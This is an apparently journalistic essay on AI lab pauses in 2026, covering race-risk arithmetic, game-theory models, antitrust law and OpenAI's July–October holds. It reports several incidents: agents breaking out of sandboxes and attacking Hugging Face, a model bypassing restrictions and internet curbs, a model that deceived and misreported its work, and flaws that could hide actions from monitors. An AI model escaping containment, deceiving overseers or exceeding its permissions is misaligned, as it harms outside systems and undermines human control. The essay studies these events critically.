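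OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Neither company promised to stop. Representative Greg Casar said that the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to delay action until the following year.

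So far, staff pressure has done more to publicize the argument over a pause than to bring one about. No public evidence shows staff forcing a lab to stop work that its leaders wanted to continue. Publicity can still matter, because politicians and outside assessors can't ask about a dangerous model they don't know exists. It may also make a pause slightly more likely, because executives would find it harder to ignore a warning quietly.

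Staff pressure has clearly succeeded only once, in 2023, when employees, investors and Microsoft all wanted Altman back. Staff who pressed for a long pause would be opposing many of those investors and risking the value of their own shares. Resignations also remove people who might have objected from inside. Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the Hugging Face attack. If the researchers who run the training refused to continue, they would put far more pressure on a chief executive than a letter or a resignation would, because the company would have to replace them before it could proceed.

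## Competition and the cost of pausing alone

A chief executive who could stop a training run may still let it continue because he expects a less careful rival to build the same system anyway. This is the main reason to doubt that a lab would pause while its competitors carried on. Anthropic made this argument in June 2026, warning that unilateral slowdowns could backfire if less cautious actors kept advancing, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). The argument is strong for only some labs, which simple arithmetic can help identify.

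### When pausing alone makes things worse

Suppose that one careful lab and several less careful ones are competing to build the first AI system that could cause a catastrophe. Let q be the chance that the careful lab gets there first, r the risk of catastrophe if it does, and s the risk if a rival does. Then:

> Total risk = qr + (1 − q)s

In an invented example, the careful lab has a 40% chance of coming first (q), its system carries a 10% risk (r) and its rival's carries a 20% risk (s), so total risk is 16%. Now suppose the careful lab pauses and halves its own risk to 5% by working on safety. If the pause lowers its chance of coming first to 30%, total risk falls slightly, to 15.5%. If the pause lowers that chance to 20%, total risk rises to 17%, even though the lab's own system is safer.

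The reason is easier to see in another form of the same formula:

> Total risk = s − q(s − r)

The careful lab reduces total risk only through the second term, its chance of coming first multiplied by its safety margin over its rivals. In the example, the pause widens that margin from 10 percentage points to 15. The pause therefore lowers total risk if the lab's chance of coming first stays above two-thirds of its original value, or about 27%.

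Whether pausing alone makes the outcome safer depends on how long the lab's lead is and what it does with the time. A lab that is a year ahead might stop for six weeks and barely reduce its chance of being first, while a lab level with its rivals could lose much more. If the pause cut the lab's own risk only from 10% to 9%, losing four points of its 40% chance of being first would be enough to cancel the benefit. Amodei argued in September that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, spent on making them behave as intended, could greatly reduce the risk. That may be right, but a lab acting alone is unlikely to have that long.

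Under this formula, the race argument also fails for a lab that is no safer than its rivals. In that case s − r is zero, so the world gains nothing from that lab coming first, and any pause that reduces the lab's own risk reduces total risk, however much ground it loses. With r and s both at 20%, for example, a pause that halves r and cuts q from 40% to 20% lowers total risk from 20% to 18%. A lab can therefore only justify continuing on these grounds if it is considerably safer than the others. Every lab may believe this about itself, but they can't all be right. OpenAI would have had trouble arguing that it was safer in the weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and Amodei conceded that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

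### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the race has one winner and that the rivals' risk is fixed. The second assumption is doubtful, because labs copy one another's safety methods. In the earlier example, the pause cut the careful lab's chance of winning to 20% and raised total risk to 17%. If the lab published what it learned, and this lowered its rivals' risk from 20% to 18%, total risk would be 15.4%, which is lower than before the pause. Amodei relies on this effect in what he calls the "Race to the Top", in which other companies adopt a responsible lab's practices. He also admits that this strategy works better for a lab in the lead and that being ahead accelerates the whole field. A lab that stays ahead for the sake of safety may therefore leave everyone less time to make AI safe.

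Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a more formal version of the race argument in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, each competitor has a given level of capability and chooses how much safety to apply:

> Score = capability − safety

The competitor with the highest score wins, and the winner's level of safety determines how likely it is to avoid a disaster, which would leave every competitor with nothing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leader's capability is 0.8 and its rival's is 0.5. If the rival takes no precautions, it scores 0.5, so the leader can apply safety up to the size of its lead, 0.3, before it loses its advantage. If the rival's capability is 0.75, that limit falls to 0.05.

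This model assumes that safety always slows development, which is often but not always true. OpenAI lost two weeks of RL training after its test environments failed, and better containment might have saved that time. The model also assumes that each competitor chooses its level of safety once, without seeing what the others do, whereas real labs watch each other and can change course.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing firms that can change their development speed at any moment, from a complete stop to full speed. Safety knowledge grows at a steady rate, more slowly than the capability of a firm at full speed. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds what current safety knowledge can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms care only about profit, so any restraint in the model comes from self-interest.

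When the danger is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing are both stable, in the sense that neither firm would gain by changing its plan alone, so the outcome depends on what each expects of the other. When the danger is high, racing is no longer stable and pacing is. Part of the calculation is simple. Let b be the rate at which profits grow when two level firms race, g the speed of safety progress as a share of top speed, and h a constant rate of disaster equivalent to the danger of racing. The firms do at least as well by pacing together as by racing together when:

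> h ≥ (1 − g)b

If racing raised profits by 20% a year and safety advanced at half of top speed, firms would profit from pacing together once the rate of disaster reached 10% a year. That threshold is alarmingly high, but it is based only on the firms' lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms which also cared about harm to society would pace more readily.

Secrecy makes this kind of restraint harder to sustain. If a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it has more to gain from abandoning restraint. This is a realistic concern, since Anthropic had finished training at least three unreleased models by October. The risk of hidden capabilities also strengthens the case for embedded evaluators. However, the model of competition leaves out much of the benefit that labs claim for a pause, because its firms can't speed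 up safety research by moving staff to it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much gloomier result for a race in which the winner gains a sizeable advantage. In such a race, the prospect of coming second removes most of the value of waiting, and the players race however large the catastrophe would be. A shared catastrophe hurts a lab whoever causes it, so if its rival will take the same risk anyway, a lab that holds back is just as exposed and gives up the winner's advantage.

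Much of the difference between these models depends on whether a lab that falls behind can catch up. Labs have done so repeatedly in recent years, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's model. But if executives come to believe that self-improving AI would make the next lead permanent, they will behave more like the players in the gloomier model, whether or not the belief is true. Beliefs about rivals can also affect behaviour whether or not they are true. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the case for a national race and says that this case usually assumes, among other things, that another actor is racing or is likely to. When every lab continues because it assumes its rivals will, the assumption proves correct.

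### The argument from China

Executives often have China in mind when they say that someone less careful would get there first. In a paper setting out two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and that they have a substantial advantage in computing power. Amodei estimates, in the passage StanislavKrym quoted, that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If every American lab stopped for six weeks while Chinese labs carried on at full speed, the pause would use up between 12% and 23% of a lead of that length.

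A pause by one American lab would use up far less of the American lead over China than a national pause, because the other American labs would still be working. Competition with China is therefore a stronger argument against a national pause that China doesn't join than against a pause by one lab, which is what labs use it to rule out. A lab that paused alone would mainly help its American rivals, so to argue against doing so it would have to claim that those rivals are dangerous too, which executives seldom say plainly.

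Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that concrete safety demands would affect the race with China by only 1–2%, starting from a tenfold American advantage in computing power. This estimate counts against the claim that any safety rule would let China win, but it doesn't settle how much a long halt would set the US back. The essay also notes that most people who discuss a complete pause want a mutual one.

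### What the company itself would lose

The formula includes only harm to the world, but an executive also has to consider harm to the company. There is little public data on the company's losses, and they are harder to total than to describe.

A lab pays for its computing power whether or not it is training anything, so the most obvious cost of a pause is idle chips. That cost is smaller for a lab with more demand than it can serve, because it can profitably use at least some of the freed chips for customers. Siddiqui reported that in September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to protect capacity for existing ones. For chips moved to customers, the cost of pausing is the difference between what they would have earned later through a better model and what they earn now.

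Delayed revenue is harder to make up. The lab loses a few weeks of extra sales if customers wait for the late product, but if a rival launches a better model during the delay, some customers will switch and may not return.

A pause could drive away researchers who want to work on the most capable models. It could also attract or keep others, as the employee letter on pacing suggests. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He has a clear interest in saying this, but if he is right, a lab that paused could lose few staff or even gain some overall.

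Investors are a newer source of pressure at Anthropic, which listed its shares in November. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) noted that the company's new wait before using a frontier model to build the next one is 14 days, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90. UNN attributed the gap to the need to balance safety against investors' demand for fast releases. That is plausible, though Amodei may be willing to accept a longer wait if it also binds his rivals. Either way, competition probably accounts for much of the gap. The share price is a poor guide to what the delay cost Anthropic, because it had already fallen below the $83 offer price in the week before the company announced the delay.

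### What the leaders said

In 2026, most of the leaders who spoke in favour of slowing down wanted to do it together. In its June statement, Anthropic asked for a way for developers to slow or pause if AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage, a narrower request than the global pause reported in headlines. According to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026), the company said a real pause would need several major companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify. These conditions are so hard to meet that Anthropic could sincerely support a pause for years without having to pause.

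| Speaker in 2026 | Position | Conditional on rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Wants an option to slow or pause together | Yes |
| Sam Altman, September | OpenAI could join a voluntary pause or slowdown, but rivals might refuse | Yes |
| Dario Amodei, September | Embedded evaluators immediately; limits on pace by agreement | No for evaluators, yes for pace |
| Demis Hassabis, September | Agreed with Amodei's proposals | Yes, as far as they concern pace |
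| Elon Musk, September | Agreed with Amodei's proposals | Yes, as far as they concern pace |
| Mark Zuckerberg, September | Doubted that the industry needed to slow down | Opposed to a joint slowdown |
| Donald Trump, September | Rejected the calls for regulation | Opposed |

None of these statements commits a lab to pausing while its rivals continue. The only unconditional commitment is Amodei's promise to let outside evaluators in to observe. In the same essay he wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which helps explain why his rivals found it easy to agree. He later said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. That remark comes closest to an unconditional promise to pause because it doesn't mention rivals, but Anthropic's written policy still makes pausing conditional on its lead.

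Altman went a little further in his public reply to Amodei. He welcomed federal safety requirements but said OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to "begin the work of providing this confidence" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). His statement commits OpenAI to showing its work is safe but leaves open whether it would slow down. Jakub Pachocki, one of OpenAI's top scientists, was more specific and urged voluntary pauses until the industry had agreed on shared safety benchmarks, according to Siddiqui.

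Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, citing Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in September. His example suggests that a company can hold back by itself when it needs to. If his account is accurate, Meta had already slowed down unilaterally, even though Zuckerberg was the leader least interested in a joint slowdown. But delaying a release is the weakest kind of pause, and the only public evidence of the reason is Meta's own statement.

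Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. He also questioned why industry leaders would ask for rules that, if strongly implemented, would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Later that month he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported. He has not opposed every form of oversight, since the voluntary White House accord of September advocated steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators. His refusal to slow development matters because several of the conditional statements depend on government help to get rivals to take part.

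In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to AI executives to hold them to their earlier statements. This is hard to do when a statement was conditional, because an executive who promised to pause if everyone else did can truthfully reply that everyone else has not paused.

### What rivals did while others paused

OpenAI disclosed its two-week halt in RL training on 18 August. PYMNTS reported the decision under the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Eight days before the disclosure, Meta had released Muse Glimmer, a model whose weights anyone can download, and Zuckerberg had urged lower American barriers for such models, according to Hindustan Times. If a rival releases a model this way during a pause, nobody can undo the release afterwards, because a company can't recall weights that other people have copied. But another rival, Anthropic, reported at the end of August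 that it had suspended some of its own riskier training.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, soon after OpenAI again halted training of its most capable models. Google restricted access to Argon at first, and more Gemini 4 releases followed in October and November. Less than three weeks before the announcement, Hassabis had agreed with Amodei's call for pacing. He had supported a plan for joint action, and no joint limit on pace existed, so he didn't break his word.

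These releases are weaker evidence for the race argument than they look. A model that appears in October has usually been in training for months, so Google could hardly have decided to build Gemini 4 because OpenAI had stopped. To learn how rivals respond to a pause, outsiders would need to know whether those rivals brought forward training runs, added chips or cut safety tests short, and labs rarely publish this. Also, even in the pacing outcome of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up, while the leader waits. Releases by a company catching up are therefore compatible with the leader slowing down.

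OpenAI's experience also suggests that a lab can pause briefly without visibly losing customers. It launched Astra in early September, within weeks of the two-week RL halt, and soon had more demand for its top subscription than it could serve. The halt may still have been quite disruptive inside the company. A six-month pause would be a much harder test, and no rival's behaviour in 2026 shows what would happen during one.

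### Why labs can't simply agree to stop

Labs could avoid the competitive disadvantage of pausing alone by agreeing to pause together, but American competition law makes such an agreement risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies considering such a deal, explains that courts could treat an agreement to slow development as a restriction on output, much like an agreement between carmakers to make fewer cars.

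Whether labs can legally agree to pause together depends largely on which antitrust test a court applies. If the court sees a "naked" restriction, one whose only purpose is to limit production, the agreement is illegal *per se*, and Holland & Knight think a safety justification is unlikely to save it. If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, the court applies the rule of reason and weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. Labs that fund safety research jointly but set their own timetables are therefore in a much better legal position than labs that simply promise each other to slow down. A coordinated pause, however, would need an agreement on timetables. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers only partial protection.

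On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's xAI), seeking to represent subscribers nationwide. Huamani reported their claim that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of the subscriptions. The complaint relies largely on public replies to the essay from Altman, Musk and Hassabis on the day it appeared. It is far from obvious that agreeing with an essay on social media amounts to a contract or conspiracy, and no lab is known to have delayed anything because of those replies. Still, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even public support.

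In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million for colluding with Daimler to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust gases. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) cites the case as a precedent in the debate over whether AI labs could agree to pause. The carmakers held back a technology that protected the public, whereas the labs would be holding back one they consider dangerous. But both cases involve competitors agreeing to restrict technical development, and the labs would need to persuade a regulator that their purpose makes a difference.

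Amodei anticipated the antitrust problem and suggested that the government mediate talks between labs or issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". By early October, AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

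Their suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement that slows the leading labs also protects them from one another. If smaller companies can't afford to follow its rules, it protects the leading labs from newcomers too. The state-run China Daily made a related complaint about the international part of the plan, writing that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global", according to Tom's Hardware.

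Other officials have said that the labs don't need an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, inviting any frontier lab with a concern to a meeting. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also thinks the companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. These reassurances cover sharing information about attacks, vulnerabilities and defences, for which the government's 2014 policy on cybersecurity information is a model. That policy doesn't clearly extend to agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases.

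Antitrust law is therefore an obstacle to a joint pause but not to a unilateral one. Even the subscribers who are suing say they don't object to a company slowing its own work for safety. Labs can also ask the government to impose the same limits on everyone, which the plaintiffs accept. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed something close to this, a law that would require outside testing of the most powerful models and let the government block their deployment if the risks were unacceptable. Under such a law, a lab wouldn't lose customers to a rival that released an equally dangerous model, at least within the United States. But the government's power would cover only deployment, so a lab could still train its next model while its last one was blocked.

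## OpenAI's pauses between July and October 2026

OpenAI slowed its work repeatedly in the second half of 2026, without waiting for its rivals to join or for Congress to grant an antitrust exemption. It disclosed six pauses, which included withdrawing one model from its own staff and deciding not to release another. No pause whose length it has published lasted more than two weeks.

| What stopped | Trigger | Length | Condition for restarting | Outside check on the stop |
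|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use of a long-running internal model | Unwanted actions during internal use | Not published; over before 20 July | New tests, training and monitoring | None named |
| RL training of models meant for release | Hugging Face attack; early tests of Astra | Two weeks; exact dates not published | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | None named |
| Largest planned RL run | The same | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements | None named |
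| Astra work that fell short of new security rules | OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating | From 7 August; ended job by job | Each job meets the rules | None named, though OpenAI promised outside tests of the model |
| Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | An agent in training reached the internet | 20 September to 1 October | Gap closed and further attack tests done | None named |
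| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and overstepping in internal tests | Announced 28 September; no end date | None stated | None named |

The halt to RL training, the hold on the largest run and the restrictions on Astra overlapped, so it makes more sense to count them as one slowdown than three.

### The model OpenAI took away from its staff

On 20 July OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal access to a model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had earlier disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. When older models ran into a restriction, they usually stopped and returned to the user, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack. The benchmark's instructions called for a public post on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the model got past the restrictions on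 outside access to post there.

OpenAI then trained the model to remember instructions over longer sessions and added a monitor that follows a whole session rather than single actions. To test these safeguards, it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low severity. Replaying real failures is a good way to decide whether to restart, but OpenAI itself judged how severe the missed actions were. One action it rated as low severity was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop, if it hadn't timed out.

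OpenAI probably gave up little with this hold, since only some staff had access to the model and it was not on sale. The hold also did little to protect the rest of the company. OpenAI had given staff limited access again several weeks before 20 July, so it knew before the attack on Hugging Face that at least one of its models would break out of a restricted environment to finish a task.

### The attack on Hugging Face

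In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with fewer safeguards than its products have. Agents, which are copies of a model that work through a task on their own, exploited weaknesses in shared software to leave their isolated environments, coordinate with one another and enter outside systems in search of answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks in one test had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed with each other during the attack. The agents began breaching Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. OpenAI connected the alert to the intrusion a day later. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.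 The attack didn't improve the agents' scores, because most agents already had an answer that OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted.

### The August slowdown

OpenAI's first response was broader than the pause that the press later covered. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way of running code, then checked each job before letting it resume. It also quarantined the weights of the research model behind most of the attack.

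The two-week stop of RL training covered the latest models "intended for deployment". ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI "would pause" some training, but OpenAI described the two weeks in the past tense, and in September it said they came after the Hugging Face incident. The public therefore seems to have learned of the stop only once it was over, too late for anyone outside OpenAI to observe it. OpenAI still hasn't given its start and end dates.

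OpenAI has a good answer to Amodei's question about what a lab would do with the extra time. It attacked its own research environments to find weaknesses, isolated those environments more strictly, extended its monitoring and moved staff to security and alignment. OpenAI tested its newer monitoring on records of the July attack and concluded that the monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is a specific improvement, though a monitor that catches an attack is easier to build when the details of the attack are already known.

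Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, said that the company had paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint and redirected the engineers, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. This is a substantial share of a company's engineering, but it is only a rough indication of what OpenAI gave up because it doesn't measure lost model development.

The largest planned RL run, meant for future versions of Astra, stayed on hold for longer. On 18 August OpenAI said it was using smaller runs to study the models' behaviour, test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before going ahead. It restarted the run ten days later. OpenAI attributed the restart to new safety and security requirements, but did not publish the evidence of alignment it had gathered for that run or say what result would have made it keep waiting. Some smaller experimental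 runs were still on hold on 1 September.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

On the evening of 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had a Critical level of cyber capability. The next day it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work on the model that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. Some training and evaluation met them and continued. A significant number of jobs were still waiting on 18 August, and OpenAI was moving its safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

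By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to give Astra a Critical rating, its first for any model. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the post reporting this, OpenAI also said that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. It began rolling out the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

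OpenAI's framework required it to halt development at Critical, and whether it complied depends on when that duty began. If the duty began with the formal rating, there was almost nothing left to halt, because OpenAI announced at the same time that its safeguards were adequate. If it began on 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule out a Critical rating, OpenAI halted only the jobs that failed its new rules. That is defensible if the jobs that continued were safe enough, but OpenAI wrote the rules and decided which jobs passed.

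OpenAI's tests gave it some reason for confidence in Astra. The model refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol went after off-limits targets 56% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But when the UK's AI Security Institute ran Astra in simulations without its standard safeguards, Astra made unsanctioned attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The results don't strictly conflict, because the tests differed and Astra may have behaved as it did because it recognised a simulation, but they show how much a judgement about Astra's alignment depends on who designs the test.

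The release was also a compromise. At first, only a small group of testers got Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream, so the restriction probably lost it some business, but the prospect of those sales also gave it a reason to release the model soon. Outsiders can't calculate the total delay because OpenAI had not announced a release date for Astra before it slowed down.

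### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, an agent in a training run that was supposed to have no live internet access bypassed its restrictions and asked an outside chatbot questions while trying to solve a research task about the author of a blog post. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Inference means running a model, so the pause affected researchers who wanted to use or test these models as well as those training them, which made it the broadest of OpenAI's pauses.

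Some reports give an earlier date for the incident. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates it to 2 September, which is probably a mistake. OpenAI's own account gives 20 September, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

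The incident was an early test of OpenAI's 30-minute rule for unexplained alerts. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and there was confusion over whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the rule covered this alert, staff overran the limit by about two hours. They still did much better than in July, when eight days passed between the first breach of Hugging Face and OpenAI's security alert.

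This time OpenAI stated its conditions before it restarted, which were to confirm that the gap was closed and to carry out further attack tests. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI said it had not found a route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This assurance is limited, because a capable agent may manage an attack that isn't trivial.

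These findings reflect badly on the August restart. OpenAI had resumed its largest RL run only 23 days before the September incident, on the grounds that its new requirements were in place. Either those requirements were too weak or OpenAI hadn't applied them everywhere they were needed. The affected training run may not have been the one that resumed in August, but both ran in research environments that OpenAI had spent the summer securing.

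OpenAI kept one restriction after the pause ended. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and intends to continue until it considers its safeguards adequate, Business Standard reported in October. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* noted that the company had not said what improvements would justify restoring access. OpenAI says the models don't need the live internet for training and has built an offline collection of web pages instead. The restriction may therefore hinder training little, but it could prevent more harm than the 11-day stop did.

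OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved in the incident. The training process had already correctly penalised that kind of behaviour, but the model had done it anyway. The company has not said how much work it gave up by abandoning the model.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. Citing The Wall Street Journal, Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

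OpenAI's decision looks more like a cancellation than a pause, because the company did not name a condition under which it would release this version. But it didn't abandon the underlying work. Jain said that OpenAI would look for the cause of the problems and correct them with further RL training. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reported that future GPT-6 models would use the same base model, which lets OpenAI keep most of the value of what it had spent on pretraining.

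Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before. Both releases therefore fell within the 11-day pause, in the same week that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. This is consistent with a pause aimed at dangerous research environments, but the pause did not stop OpenAI from competing for customers.

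### Why OpenAI stopped

OpenAI says it paused because its safeguards had fallen behind its models. It may also have been reacting to a serious security breach as any company would, responding to public and political pressure, or coping with a shortage of computing power.

Much of the summer slowdown was ordinary incident response. Agents had attacked Hugging Face and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Even a company with no interest in AI safety would have had to secure its systems after that. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026), but it later listed the delay to its RL runs among its responses to the incident. The September stop also came after a breach, and OpenAI again restarted after making repairs.

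Incident response doesn't explain the restrictions on Astra nearly as well. Astra took no part in the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI restricted work on it because of what it found in tests. Incident response also doesn't explain why OpenAI abandoned the model from the September incident, since a company that only wanted to close a security gap could have done so and carried on training. These decisions are the best evidence that OpenAI was making some safety judgements of its own. Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, gave a second-hand account of concern among researchers in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), saying they had found the problem to be "more long-term and widespread" than they first thought.

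GPT-6.1 Astra is a more ambiguous case. An assistant that misreports its work and uses outside services without permission is dangerous, but also a bad product, so OpenAI might have withheld Astra even if nobody there worried about catastrophic risk. Still, shortly before its developer conference, the company passed up what Gangwar described as a major expected improvement in handling tasks without human help.

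OpenAI was under political pressure by this point. An article on Representative Lieu's office website covered the restrictions on Astra alongside a proposed AI Kill Switch Act. In September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to bar OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. OpenAI had also just told The New York Times that its agents had targeted the websites of two federal agencies. But President Trump was pushing the other way, saying "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Business Today's *No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness*. OpenAI also seems to have disclosed the two-week stop only after it ended, whereas a company that paused mainly to please its critics would have wanted them to know at once. Outside pressure may have influenced what OpenAI said about its pauses more than its decisions to pause.

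A shortage of computing power is the least convincing explanation for the pauses. OpenAI spent a vast amount of computing power on the agents that attacked its research environments, according to Business Standard, and its new monitoring uses more. A company trying to free chips would also have had little reason to stop jobs that failed a security rule while allowing similar jobs that passed. Stopping RL training does free chips, though, and OpenAI was short of capacity for customers in September. It hasn't published what it did with the freed chips, so some may well have gone to customers, which would have made the pauses less of a sacrifice than they looked.

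The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will interrupt valuable work for days or weeks when its own systems have visibly failed, but weaker evidence that it would do so for a danger that had not yet caused an incident. The restrictions on Astra came closest to that, but they left part of the model's development running. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) took the sceptical view in August that although OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases and pausing some work, "neither is stopping."

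### What outsiders confirmed

The Hugging Face attack itself is well established. Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The security company CrowdStrike advised OpenAI and helped validate its account. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, separately investigated the agents' behaviour. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and they can check what happened on their own systems.

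OpenAI is almost the only source for the pauses. The White House official quoted in August confirmed that the company had told the government it planned to delay Astra, but didn't say that anyone had checked whether particular training runs stopped. No public account names an outside body that verified when a pause began or what it covered, or that approved the restart.

METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026 and published their results on 22 October. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes. The review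 is therefore evidence that OpenAI's systems needed work, but it can't show that they were ready when training resumed on 1 October.

OpenAI has since given outsiders closer access. On 16 November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as OpenAI's first embedded assessors, who are to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. This could make it much easier to check OpenAI's next claim that its safeguards are ready, but the assessors arrived too late to help with any of the six holds.

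### OpenAI's position since October

In September Altman wrote that by pacing "we do not mean 'stopping'". According to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, he told the UN Security Council later that month that developers shouldn't train an AI system unless they could make a strong case that it would remain under human control. Taken literally, this would require a lab to stop whenever it couldn't make that case. The Tribune also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading companies had kept releasing advanced models despite their calls to slow down.

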